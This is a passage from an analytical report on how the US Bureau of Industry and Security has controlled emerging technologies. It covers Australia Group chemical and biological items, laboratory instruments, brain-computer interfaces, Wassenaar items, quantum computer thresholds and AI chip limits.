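The United States never announced foreign support for its control on satellite software, and the control lapsed. BIS had more success with chemistry and biology, where it controlled four groups of items as emerging or Section 1758 technologies between June 2020 and December 2024. Each time it had the agreement of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls against chemical and biological weapons. Over the same years BIS studied brain-computer interfaces, another of the fourteen categories in its 2018 notice, but controlled none.

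### The Australia Group route

Australia, 14 other countries and the European Commission formed the Australia Group in 1985, after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. It now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. They keep public lists of chemicals, organisms, toxins and equipment that could help a weapons programme. Russia, which can block any change at Wassenaar, is not a member. Neither is China, so the lists do not bind Chinese producers, though some countries outside the group copy the lists.

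The members have recent attacks in mind when they revise the lists. After the June 2024 plenary, the chair of the Australia Group (2024) recalled the use of chemical weapons in Syria, the 2018 nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury and the 2020 nerve agent poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Members also follow a "no-undercut" policy, under which a government consults its partners before it approves a sale that one of them has refused.

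The group can act between plenaries. When members reach a provisional decision, they set a deadline, and the decision stands if no government objects by then. In February 2020 they met in Bratislava and used this procedure to complete a set of changes within the month. BIS had written the same changes into American law by June.

| What BIS controlled | BIS first published | Australia Group agreed | US control in force | Comments |
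|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 chemicals and a type of culture vessel | June 2020 | February 2020 | June 2020 | No draft to comment on |
| Software for DNA machines | November 2020 | May 2021 | October 2021 | 4 |
| Four marine toxins | May 2022 | July 2022 | January 2023 | 2 |
| Peptide synthesisers | September 2022 | June 2024 | December 2024 | 5 on the inquiry, none on the draft |
| Laboratory instruments | January 2025 | Not an Australia Group control | January 2025 | Invited after it took effect |

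### Twenty-four chemicals and a culture vessel

The changes agreed in Bratislava covered 24 precursor chemicals (ingredients for chemical weapons), a virus, and rigid single-use chambers for growing cells or microbes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) called the chemicals and the chambers emerging technologies but added the virus without that label.

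The agencies had found that, without controls, a chemical weapons programme could exploit the chemicals. BIS did not argue that the chemicals were new. Each has a registry number, so an exporter can look it up instead of interpreting a definition.

The chambers were newer. Disposable models that needed no separate holder had recently won a large share of the market in the United States and abroad, and they could do the work of equipment already on the list. BIS was therefore extending an existing control to cover a new product, much as Wassenaar members had done with 3D printers for turbine blades. BIS expected the whole rule to bring no more than 25 extra licence applications a year.

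The law firm DLA Piper described these items to clients in *First emerging technologies identified and controlled for export in the EAR* (2020) and expected controls on "more prevalent" technologies, such as AI and robotics, to follow soon. The list of precursors was much narrower than the industries BIS had named in 2018. BIS reported 42 controlled technologies by September 2022, but it probably counted the 24 chemicals individually, since its other rules under the section added only a few items each. If so, this rule supplied more than half of the total, which makes that total less impressive.

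### Software for machines that assemble DNA

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA in the order its user specifies, and an assembler joins strands into longer pieces. Software turns a stored sequence into instructions for these machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already controlled the more capable machines, as well as the genetic material of dangerous organisms. BIS (2020) explained in its November proposal that someone with the machine and the software might be able to make that material themselves and so get around the control on it.

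The final rule, *Expansion of Controls on Certain Biological Equipment "Software"* (2021), covers only software that is designed for a machine on the control list and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". These elements are pieces of DNA that do something in a cell, such as genes.

One commenter objected to the phrase "capable of" because software might have capabilities that its makers never intended and an exporter doesn't know about. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens would have been far too narrow. This is reasonable, because a company would hardly ever design or advertise a product for that purpose.

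Security companies raised a similar objection to the definition of intrusion software, but the wording of this entry did less harm because it covers only software for certain machines, whose makers already have to know the export rules. Intrusion software can run on any computer. The link to a machine also means that the entry doesn't cover a program that designs DNA sequences but has no connection to a listed machine, even if the program is an AI model that does the design work better.

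BIS rejected the other objections too. One commenter argued, as the Semiconductor Industry Association had in 2019, that Section 1758 covers only know-how, not software. BIS answered that the investment law counts goods and software on the control list as critical technologies, and that Congress had used "technologies" in the same broad sense in Section 1758. Another commenter worried that the control would hurt research with allies, but BIS pointed out that exports to Australia Group countries would generally not need a licence. A third supported the control and warned that automated benchtop machines could let unskilled people do dangerous work.

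The comments led to no substantive changes. BIS changed one phrase, from software "for the operation of" the machines to software "designed for" them, which matched the group's text. It did not discuss which foreign companies made such software, but the group's decision committed the other members to control such software too. BIS expected 15 licence applications a year.

### Marine toxins

In May 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2022) proposed unilateral controls on four naturally occurring marine toxins. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction* notes that BIS used the toxins to illustrate why it was dropping the distinction between emerging and foundational technologies. The toxins were already known, and no country had a monopoly on them. BIS based its case for controls on new methods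 and equipment that made them easier to produce in pure form.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended the control to be unilateral only briefly. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, said in a statement that comments would feed into an American proposal to the Australia Group that July. The group adopted the proposal about six weeks after BIS published its draft. The American control took effect only in January 2023, so it was never unilateral in practice.

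BIS received two comments. One was about COVID vaccine patents and was unrelated to the proposal. The other asked whether a control on the toxins would also cover the genes involved in making them. BIS replied that the existing text was clear enough and did not change the wording.

The final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023), also removed controls on cholera toxin. The toxin had no significant medical or commercial use when the group listed it. Medical researchers later used it widely, and it had never been the main focus of a weapons programme, so the members decided that the burden of the control outweighed its benefit. Supplier groups often find it hard to take an item off a list. Here the members could compare a known medical benefit with a known and fairly small danger, which they usually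 cannot do for a new technology.

### Peptide synthesisers

A peptide is a chain of amino acids, and a protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape. Some toxins are peptides or proteins. Chemists made the first peptide bond more than a century ago, and machines that build the chains automatically have been common in laboratories for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) noted that established methods reliably made chains of about 50 amino acids, but newer machines could make chains of more than 100, and make them faster.

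BIS asked for comments on controlling automated peptide synthesizers in September 2022 and received five. One commenter said the machines could not make most of the toxins on the control list. Others said that people could make peptides by hand, that most large-scale production was still manual, and that the main suppliers of the materials were outside the United States. A common complaint was that customers would buy unrestricted machines from Europe instead. Companies feared that the controls would hurt American leadership and do little to stop the spread of biological weapons, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chem/Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024).

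BIS accepted several of these points. It agreed that present machines could make only shorter toxins, though it considered those dangerous too, and that the same features helped drug researchers. It still published a draft entry in April 2023, and nobody commented on it.

The draft covered automated machines that could make chains of more than 75 amino acids and produce 100 milligrams at 75 per cent purity in one run. The final entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), covers automated ones that can make at least one millimole of peptide, based on the largest reaction vessels that fit the machine. The new threshold is probably easier to check, since length and purity also depend on the peptide and the operator's skill. But BIS had justified the control largely by the growing length of the chains, and the final entry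 does not mention length.

The change came through the Australia Group, since BIS received no comments on its draft. The group's decision also addressed the complaint about Europe. It committed European governments to control the same machines, so American companies no longer faced a rule that their main rivals escaped. The decision came 21 months after the first inquiry.

In the same rule, BIS added another precursor chemical and another toxin but did not treat them as Section 1758 technologies. They were the same kind of item as the chemicals of 2020 and the toxins of 2022, which differed in that BIS had reviewed them under the section's procedure.

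### Laboratory instruments and data for AI

In January 2025 BIS placed export controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument without going through the Australia Group. Its main concern, set out in *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), was that a country could use the data the instruments produce to train AI systems for military purposes such as enhancing soldiers' performance, connecting brains to machines, designing new materials and "possibly biological weapons".

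The first kind is the flow cytometer, which measures several characteristics of each cell as it passes the detectors. The entry covers instruments with at least 26 detectors or channels and those specially designed for spectral analysis, which records a fuller range of the light coming from each cell. BIS did not explain why it chose 26.

The second kind is the liquid chromatography mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its molecules by their mass. BIS controlled only those specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, the study of whole proteins instead of fragments. It set no numerical threshold for these, so an exporter has to work out what the maker designed the instrument to do. BIS excluded instruments of both kinds that American regulators allow to be sold as medical devices.

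These were existing commercial products, and BIS had previously controlled them only lightly. Companies outside the United States also made them; Sony of Japan, for example, sells spectral flow cytometers. BIS exempted most Wassenaar members from the licence requirement and allowed exceptions for many other countries, but it would normally refuse a licence for China. WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) quotes BIS's finding that the instruments are "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets".

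BIS expected about 1,170 licence applications a year, compared with 40 for the peptide synthesisers. It cited its general powers under the 2018 Act instead of Section 1758, so it did not need to publish a draft first. The rule took effect on publication, and BIS accepted comments for two months afterwards. It does not appear to have revised the rule since.

An instrument is much easier to control than a dataset or an AI model, because it is a physical product that a company ships and its detectors can be counted. But this control depends on a longer chain of assumptions than the earlier ones did. For the instrument to contribute to a weapon, a foreign laboratory would have to buy it, collect enough data, train a useful model and then apply that model to the weapon. The laboratory could also train on data that others have published, which BIS does not control, or buy from a maker outside the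 United States.

### The inquiry into brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, analyses them and turns them into commands for a machine. Some systems use surgically implanted electrodes, while others read electrical activity through the scalp. A person with a spinal cord injury might use one to move a cursor or a robotic arm. In its October 2021 *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls*, BIS also mentioned stroke, cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses patients.

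BIS thought that armies might eventually use brain-computer interfaces to improve soldiers' decisions or to operate crewed and uncrewed vehicles. But by the bureau's figures, 15 to 30 per cent of people could not produce brain signals strong enough to work an interface.

BIS had no draft entry for brain-computer interfaces. It asked twelve numbered questions, including whether the United States was ahead of other countries, whether foreign companies already sold devices, and whether software or sensors were advancing faster. Others dealt with ethics, the risk that hackers might manipulate the signals, and whether the technology could give the United States or an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. For the toxins, BIS had answered the equivalent of that last question before it published anything.

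About 13 of the comments on the 2018 notice dealt with brain-computer interfaces, and BIS summarised them in 2021. One commenter said the technology was at an early stage but already available in Wassenaar countries and elsewhere. Another warned that broad controls could hold back research on health care and devices for disabled people. An aerospace company feared that engineers would stop sharing information. Others wanted any control to be multilateral and to cover only core technology that nobody outside the United States had.

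In February 2023 BIS held a two-day conference on export controls for brain-computer interfaces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said that comments on the 2021 notice had improved its understanding and that it wanted to learn more about the state of the technology. The first day covered commercial products and medical regulation, according to the programme in *Export Controls for BCI Conference at the U.S Department of Commerce*. The second began with a basic introduction to export controls, which suggests that BIS expected many attendees to be new to them.

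Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* (2023) reported that officials thought brain-computer interfaces might eventually give foreign governments military advantages. Companies and neurotechnology advocates warned against restricting a field that could bring major medical benefits. Congress was pressing the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to move faster on emerging technologies in general.

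### Why no control followed

BIS has still not controlled brain-computer interfaces as a category, and by July 2026 the Commerce Department had withdrawn its planned proposal. The department does not appear to have explained why, so any explanation has to come from comparing this case with those where it acted.

The medical argument probably made officials cautious, but it cannot be the whole explanation. BIS controlled peptide synthesisers even though drug researchers use them. In 2025 it exempted instruments that regulators had cleared as medical devices, to meet hospitals' needs. It could have written a similar exemption for implants, though that would not have helped researchers whose devices were still in trials.

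A larger difference is that officials had no particular weapon in mind for brain-computer interfaces. BIS could justify controls on chemicals, toxins and DNA software in a sentence or two, because everyone understood what a chemical or biological weapon was and the agencies only had to judge whether the item would help to make one. With brain-computer interfaces, they would first have had to decide which military use mattered. BIS could have set a threshold on the number of electrodes, as it later did with detectors in cytometers, but nobody had shown how many electrodes would make an interface useful to an army.

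Governments also want different things from the two kinds of control. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and the United States and its partners in the Australia Group have given them up, so members lose no military option by restricting the ingredients. No treaty bans brain-computer interfaces, and the Pentagon has funded research on them for years. A control on them would have aimed to preserve an American lead, and allies with their own research might see no reason to help.

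This was harder because there was no suitable group. The Australia Group deals only with chemical and biological weapons, so the United States would probably have had to take a proposal to Wassenaar, where Russia has a veto. BIS could have acted alone, as it did with the laboratory instruments, but commenters had warned that unilateral controls would push research to other countries.

### Patients, investors and China since 2025

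Foreign availability of brain-computer interfaces is no longer in doubt. In March 2026 Chinese regulators cleared an implant made by Neuracle Medical Technology. According to Platt (2026), in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*, it was the first invasive interface for restoring movement to be cleared anywhere for routine use outside trials. China's health insurance authority gave it a billing code within 48 hours. Neuralink, the best-known American developer, was still running trials in four countries. An American licence rule could no longer keep the basic technology from China, though it might still slow access to particular components or methods.

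Restrictions on particular buyers already cover some of this trade. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* describes a company that sent neural recording systems to Chinese parties on the Entity List without a licence. Researchers use these systems to record individual neurons through electrodes in animals' brains. BIS could penalise the company because the buyers were on the list, so it did not need a control-list entry for brain-computer interfaces.

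On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed barring Americans from most new private investments in Chinese companies that develop or produce brain-computer interfaces, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026). The ban would cover implants, headsets and their software, and would extend to companies in several other parts of biotechnology, including gene sequencing and laboratory automation. The proposal sets no technical threshold for the interfaces and does not limit the ban to military uses, but it restricts investment in quantum sensing only where the sensors are meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use.

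A definition that broad would have caused serious trouble in an export control, because an American laboratory might have needed a licence to share unpublished methods with a foreign colleague. In an investment rule, it mainly affects funds and companies that want a stake in a Chinese firm, and they can still buy most publicly traded shares. The Treasury could therefore act without deciding which interfaces are militarily important. It acknowledged that its biotechnology restrictions might create public health risks or harm American businesses. It is taking comments until 7 December 2026, but none of its questions is specifically about brain-computer interfaces.

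## Chip-design software, new semiconductor materials and quantum computers

For electronics, computing and aerospace, the United States normally seeks agreement on controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block any change. Members agreed to control two batches of emerging technologies, in 2019 and 2021. Agreement became much harder after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States and its allies began writing matching controls into their own laws. Quantum computers are the main example.

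### Six technologies agreed in 2019

Wassenaar's 42 members revise their list by consensus once a year, at a plenary meeting. The list binds them politically but not legally, as SIPRI notes. BIS identified six of the technologies agreed at the December 2019 meeting as emerging and published controls on them in October 2020, ahead of the other changes from that meeting (Federal Register, 2020).

Three of the six concerned manufacturing:

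- Hybrid machine tools build up a metal part like a 3D printer and also cut it to shape. Manufacturers had been adding printing to cutting machines for several years. BIS made clear that a cutting machine on the list does not escape control by gaining a printer.
- Computational lithography software corrects the patterns on the masks used in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest features on chips. These masks cast shadows and scatter light, so the software distorts the pattern in advance to make it print correctly.
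- Wafer-finishing know-how is needed to polish silicon discs to within 20 nanometres of flat across each small site. Makers of 5-nanometre chips, which were just entering mass production, needed wafers of this quality.

Two more items concerned surveillance. One was forensic tools, which get past the lock on a phone or computer and copy its raw data. Police had used them for years, and armies increasingly used them on devices found on the battlefield. The other was software that lets police search a telephone company's data by name or number, then map that person's contacts or movements. BIS left the know-how behind forensic tools uncontrolled because the techniques were well known and security staff exchange them when they respond to attacks. Concern about such exchanges had also led Wassenaar to soften its control on intrusion software.

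The last item was sub-orbital craft, which fly above the stratosphere and land without completing an orbit. The existing entries for rockets and satellites might not have covered a reusable spaceplane that forms one stage of a launcher.

Most of these technologies were therefore on sale or close to it, and several of the controls closed gaps in older entries. The law firm Dechert's *New Export Controls* (2020) observed that BIS did not respond to industry's comments on the 2018 notice and presented the rule as a Wassenaar obligation. BIS had in effect waited for allies before imposing a control, as the Semiconductor Industry Association wanted. Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update*, a guide for investors, notes that BIS might have been able to adopt some of these multilateral controls without Section 1758, although the section sometimes let it move faster.

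### Four technologies agreed in 2021

The next batch of controls came from the December 2021 Wassenaar plenary, the last before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. BIS adopted them in August 2022 in *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022).

Two of the four were semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond. Engineers expected devices made from them to withstand higher voltages and temperatures than those made from gallium nitride and silicon carbide, the leading materials for high-power and microwave electronics. The new devices were still in development, but BIS already controlled wafers of the two older materials, so it only had to add gallium oxide and diamond to the same entries.

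The third was pressure-gain combustion. In an ordinary gas turbine, the pressure falls as the fuel burns. Burning the fuel in pulses or detonations can make the pressure rise instead, which could improve efficiency by more than 10 per cent and make the engine smaller. BIS knew of no engine in production that worked this way. The State Department already controlled the technology for missiles and military engines, and BIS added controls on the know-how for the commercial turbines it expected to follow. Of the ten technologies in the two batches, this one came closest to what Congress had described in 2018. It was still unproven but had an obvious military use, and BIS could define it by a physical effect.

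The fourth was electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software for chips with gate-all-around transistors. This software turns an engineer's description of what a circuit should do into the layout that a factory prints. A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns a current on and off. When transistors become very small, current leaks through even when the switch is off. A gate that surrounds the current's path reduces the leak, and chipmakers needed this design for chips of 3 nanometres and below. Samsung had started producing such chips only that June.

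A single ECAD product can be used to design many kinds of chip. The new entry covered software "specially designed" for developing circuits with gate-all-around transistors. BIS acknowledged that it could be hard to tell whether a particular program met that description, partly because the relevant details might be proprietary. It asked companies which features, such as automatic wiring or the analysis of timing and heat, were especially suited to the new transistors. On the recommendation of its advisory committees, it delayed the control by 60 days and accepted comments for the first 30.

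BIS had agreed with 41 other governments to control a product before it knew exactly which programs the wording covered. It had made the same mistake with intrusion software. Only a few companies make leading ECAD software, so this time BIS had fewer exporters to consult, and any confusion affected a much smaller group than the world's security researchers.

### Russia's veto

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2022 rule, it again stressed the value of acting with other countries, but by then the Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual means of doing so, was failing. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

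CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the other members cannot simply remove Russia, because the group has no procedure for expulsion and expelling Russia would need its own consent. Founding a new group would also be difficult, because many countries base their laws on the Wassenaar list and European governments worry that a new body would openly target China.

SWP, a German foreign policy institute, has described the Wassenaar Arrangement as frozen, which is slightly too strong because the group still approves some changes. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the European Union's September 2026 update to its export controls follows decisions that Wassenaar and two other groups took in 2025. But the update also includes commitments that EU members accepted within Wassenaar beyond those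 decisions, so the group is not handling everything its Western members want to control.

A second obstacle was that, until 2022, many American allies were unwilling to control items that the supplier groups had not listed, or had no legal power to do so, according to *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the United Kingdom Parliament Committees*. They changed course when they imposed joint restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. The invasion damaged the old system of agreement but also gave allies practice in working outside it.

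In 2024 they applied this practice to advanced technology. According to CSIS, France adopted national controls on quantum computing and advanced chips in February, and Britain followed in March with a list that also covered metal printing. Canada adopted its controls in June and Italy in July. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan published theirs within three days of one another in early September, and Norway followed in October.

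France, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada set identical quantum limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*. The governments had clearly coordinated. The negotiations were secret, but the texts may have started as Wassenaar proposals that Russia blocked, which would explain the identical wording.

National lists left gaps in Europe because goods move freely inside the EU. A company could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice president of the European Commission, gave this as a reason for a single list. The Commission then added items to the EU list that EU governments supported but the supplier groups could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for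 2025*. The update came out in November 2025, more than a year and a half after the first national list in the 2024 series.

### The American rule of September 2024

The United States acted later than several of its allies, although officials had been considering a quantum control for years. Huber (2024), in *Technology Controls to Contain China’s Quantum Ambitions Are Here*, mentions an American control on quantum computers proposed in 2021. He writes that coordination between agencies reportedly held it back, and so did the fear that a unilateral restriction would slow American progress. Officials removed much of the risk of acting alone by waiting for other governments.

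In September 2024 BIS (2024) added 18 entries to the control list and revised nine. The new controls fell into three groups.

The chipmaking group included know-how for manufacturing gate-all-around transistors, which complemented the 2022 control on design software. It also included EUV masks, the etching machines used to carve these transistors, and electron microscopes and software that a competitor could use to work out the design of a finished chip. Chipmakers were already using these products or were about to.

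The metal-printing group covered high-precision machines that build metal parts. Manufacturers had developed such machines for more than 30 years and already used them to make parts for aircraft and missiles. BIS was concerned about the next generation, which could give parts properties that ordinary machines could not. BIS also controlled know-how for the coatings that protect ceramic composites in jet engines from hot, corrosive gases.

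The quantum group included complete computers and much of what a laboratory needs to build them:

- refrigerators that cool equipment to a tenth of a degree above absolute zero;
- amplifiers that read very faint signals from the computer;
- control chips that work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder;
- machines for testing quantum devices at the same temperatures;
- silicon and germanium refined to remove almost all the atoms whose magnetism disturbs stored information.

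BIS gave most of these items numbers in a new 900 series, which marks controls that partner countries have adopted outside the supplier groups. Quantum computers were numbered 4A906. The rule cited Section 1758, which requires the United States to propose the items to the relevant supplier group, where Russia can still veto them.

In principle, an American company needs a licence to export these items to any country. A new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), removes that requirement when the destination has adopted an equivalent control on the same item. For example, a company selling a powerful quantum refrigerator to a university can ship it without applying if BIS lists the university's country for refrigerators. If the country is a close ally that has not adopted the control, the company must apply, but BIS will normally approve the sale. BIS will normally refuse a sale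 to China.

Allied governments therefore have a reason to copy the American rules, because doing so gives their laboratories and companies easier access to American equipment. In CSIS's early count, nine European countries, Japan and Australia qualified for at least some of 24 technologies. BIS can add a country to the table without waiting for a plenary.

Wassenaar's list influences countries outside the group, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, but nobody knows whether they will follow a looser set of national lists as closely. CSIS adds that the exception depends on governments knowing which companies matter. If an important supplier is in a country without the control, buyers can turn to that supplier.

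### How the quantum thresholds work

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A group of qubits can be in a combination of all their possible settings. The computer changes this combination through operations called gates. A controlled-NOT, or C-NOT, gate flips one qubit depending on the state of another. Present hardware is imprecise, so each gate has a small chance of introducing an error.

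The entry combines the number of qubits with the average error of the C-NOT gate. The British law, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, lists eight pairs. Base's *ECCN 4A906* reproduces the American entry, whose first pair is the same. The last column of this table shows what each error rate would mean for a program of 1,000 C-NOT gates if errors were independent.

| Qubits | Controlled if the average C-NOT error is at most | Chance that 1,000 gates run without an error at that rate |
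|---|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 100 to 199 | 10 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 200 to 349 | 20 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 350 to 499 | 30 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 500 to 699 | 40 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 50 in 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 60 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate | – |

The limit on gate errors loosens as machines grow because a large machine can spread one unit of information over many physical qubits and use the extra ones to detect and correct errors. BIS also reasoned that a small machine with excellent qubits might be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor qubits, so neither the qubit count nor the error rate is enough by itself.

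The British text counts only working qubits that the operator can fully control and the machine can link through two-qubit gates. It excludes quantum annealers, a different type of machine that searches for good solutions to optimisation problems. D-Wave sells annealers with thousands of qubits, so a control based only on qubit count would have covered machines that governments did not intend to restrict.

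The steps in the table produce odd results near their boundaries. A computer with 99 qubits and an error rate of 5 in 10,000 is not subject to this control, but one with 100 qubits and the same error rate is.

### Why 34 qubits

A quantum computer has military value if it can do calculations that ordinary computers cannot, such as breaking the encryption that protects most communications. A machine with 34 qubits cannot do this, because an ordinary server can store its entire state.

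An exact description of the state of 34 qubits requires one complex number for each of their 2^34 possible settings, or about 17.2 billion numbers. At the usual 16 bytes each, these take up about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped server. The server can then simulate the quantum computer by updating the numbers after each gate, without the errors of quantum hardware.

Each additional qubit doubles the memory an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum computer. Fifty qubits would need about 18 petabytes, which only the largest computing centres have, and 60 would need more than any computer holds. If governments had wanted to control only machines that a server could not simulate in this way, they would have chosen a threshold above 34 qubits.

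The governments that acted first did not explain their choice. According to Tom's Hardware, when New Scientist contacted dozens of countries about the export limits, Britain cited national security and refused to elaborate. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from the German research network DFN, found no valid official justification for the limits, which also applied to machines too weak for practical use. DFN guessed that governments feared today's hardware could help someone build a more powerful machine later.

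BIS said something similar in September 2024. It had determined that a "near-term generation" of computers would reach 34 qubits at the specified error rates, and that such a machine would be highly sophisticated. The threshold therefore measures engineering skill. A laboratory that can build 34 qubits with only one error in 10,000 gates has solved problems that also arise in building a much larger computer, and a buyer could study the machine to learn the solutions. This is a reasonable answer to the server calculation, but BIS still did not explain why it chose 34 instead of, say, 30 or 50.

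There is a good case for setting a threshold before any machine reaches it. No company loses existing sales, so few have a reason to oppose the control, and developers know in advance when they will need a licence. Quantum computing also did not have a problem that the Cambridge researchers had foreseen for early controls, the lack of a known parameter to measure. Physicists already compared machines by qubit numbers and gate errors. These measures apply whether the qubits are superconducting circuits, trapped ions or single atoms.

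The controls on parts do not have this advantage. BIS based its refrigerator limit on systems already on sale, so suppliers faced licence requirements from the start. Superconducting quantum computers need these refrigerators, but trapped-ion ones can work without them. Huber warned that some competing designs would never succeed and that controls on them would be "a wasteful shot in the dark". His objection applies much more to the refrigerators than to complete computers.

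### Quantum machines in 2026 and China's suppliers

By the end of 2025 the best machines were close to the limits. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits and an average two-qubit error of about 33 in 10,000, more than three times the limit for its size. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, had 98 qubits and an error of about 8 in 10,000. The limit at that size is 1 in 10,000, so Helios was not controlled, but a version with two more qubits and the same error would be.

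IonQ, another American developer, planned 256-qubit machines for 2026, and the limit for machines of that size is 20 in 10,000. The threshold therefore probably falls within the current generation of machines, about as BIS expected in 2024. The control on complete computers will now start to affect sales.

Many companies rent out time on their quantum computers over the internet, so customers can use one without owning it. IBM blocks Chinese internet addresses from its service, according to Huber, but the export-control entry restricts the export of the machine.

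Before the American rule appeared, Huber argued that broad quantum controls would not preserve an American lead for more than a decade. In May 2024 BIS had put 22 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in China's quantum progress. Researchers in Hefei, the centre of Chinese quantum research, told Huber that the restrictions were a nuisance but helped local suppliers. A Chinese amplifier maker gave laboratories discounted samples, which they tested and commented on. QuantumCTek, a company on the Entity List, claimed its refrigerator was competitive with foreign ones.

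Companies have an interest in exaggerating such successes, and Huber relied on a small number of conversations. Still, China already had strong researchers and government money, and foreign restrictions gave its suppliers customers. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, also describes a growing commercial quantum sector in China that Western accounts often belittle. Matching controls can stop a Chinese laboratory from buying a refrigerator in Finland after an American company refuses to sell it one, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from making refrigerators.

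European companies now complain about how governments apply the controls. In October 2026, Ivezic reported in *Quantum Export Controls* that QuIC, an association of European quantum companies, wanted faster licensing and South Korea added to the EU's general licence for close partners. Ivezic noted that QuIC gave no data on how long licences take, so its paper does not show how much the delays cost.

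### The concession on foreign researchers

BIS was much less strict about people than about equipment. The deemed-export rule would have required licences for Chinese, Russian and some other foreign nationals working with controlled quantum technology in American laboratories. BIS wrote that this would be "devastating" to progress in the field. More than half of American degrees in quantum-related subjects go to temporary residents, and employers already could not find enough specialists.

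BIS therefore issued a general licence, which lets American employers share controlled quantum software and know-how with these foreign nationals without applying, unless a person is on a restricted list. It covers both new and existing employees. Employers must send BIS a yearly report with roughly the information in a licence application, and tell BIS within 30 days when such an employee leaves. If BIS objects to a particular person's access, it can require a licence.

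The arrangement resembles the Internet Association's 2019 proposal, with reporting in place of licensing. But BIS required licences for the same nationalities in metal printing, saying it lacked comparable information about that field.

The concession still allows a kind of knowledge transfer that Congress had worried about in 2018. An American company cannot normally sell a quantum refrigerator to a laboratory in Hefei, but it can teach a Chinese engineer in the United States how to build one, and the engineer may later go home. According to Huber, Chinese physicists gained experience with cold atoms at the University of Heidelberg before returning to a leading university in Hefei. He thought limits on the movement of people would slow China more than controls on equipment, but would also deprive Western laboratories of Chinese expertise.

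BIS asked for comments on what would happen if it withdrew the general licence, including how many employees would be affected and whether companies would move their research abroad. eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* shows that the licence's reporting duty was still in the regulations in June 2026. BIS has not published the reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the licence covers or whether BIS has ever intervened.

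## AI chips and model weights: controls that measure computing power

In 2018 BIS described AI as a list of eleven techniques, which was too broad to turn into a rule. In 2020 it described one kind of AI software by four steps the program performed, and developers found ways to do the job without them. In October 2022 BIS turned to hardware. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips running for months, so limiting the supply of chips limits who can train such models, whatever techniques they use. Chips are also easier to define in a rule, because manufacturers publish their speed.

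In January 2025 BIS extended the idea to AI models with a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The amount of computation used in training determined which models the control covered. BIS withdrew it before anyone had to comply with it, but the chip controls are still in force.

### The October 2022 rule

Nvidia had been selling its A100 AI chip since 2020, including to Chinese companies. BIS was restricting this established product to slow AI, which was still developing. Officials therefore did not have to guess what the chip could do, which is the problem with acting early in Collingridge's dilemma. But acting late meant that the rule took existing sales away from American companies.

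According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. The new entry, 3A090, covered chips that met both of these conditions:

- the chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more;
- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, comes to 4,800 or more.

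The bits measure how precisely the chip records each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bits gives a similar score whichever figure the maker advertises. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers, and both 312 × 16 and 624 × 8 equal 4,992. The A100 exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, so it only just met both conditions, and BIS appears to have written the entry with that chip in mind.

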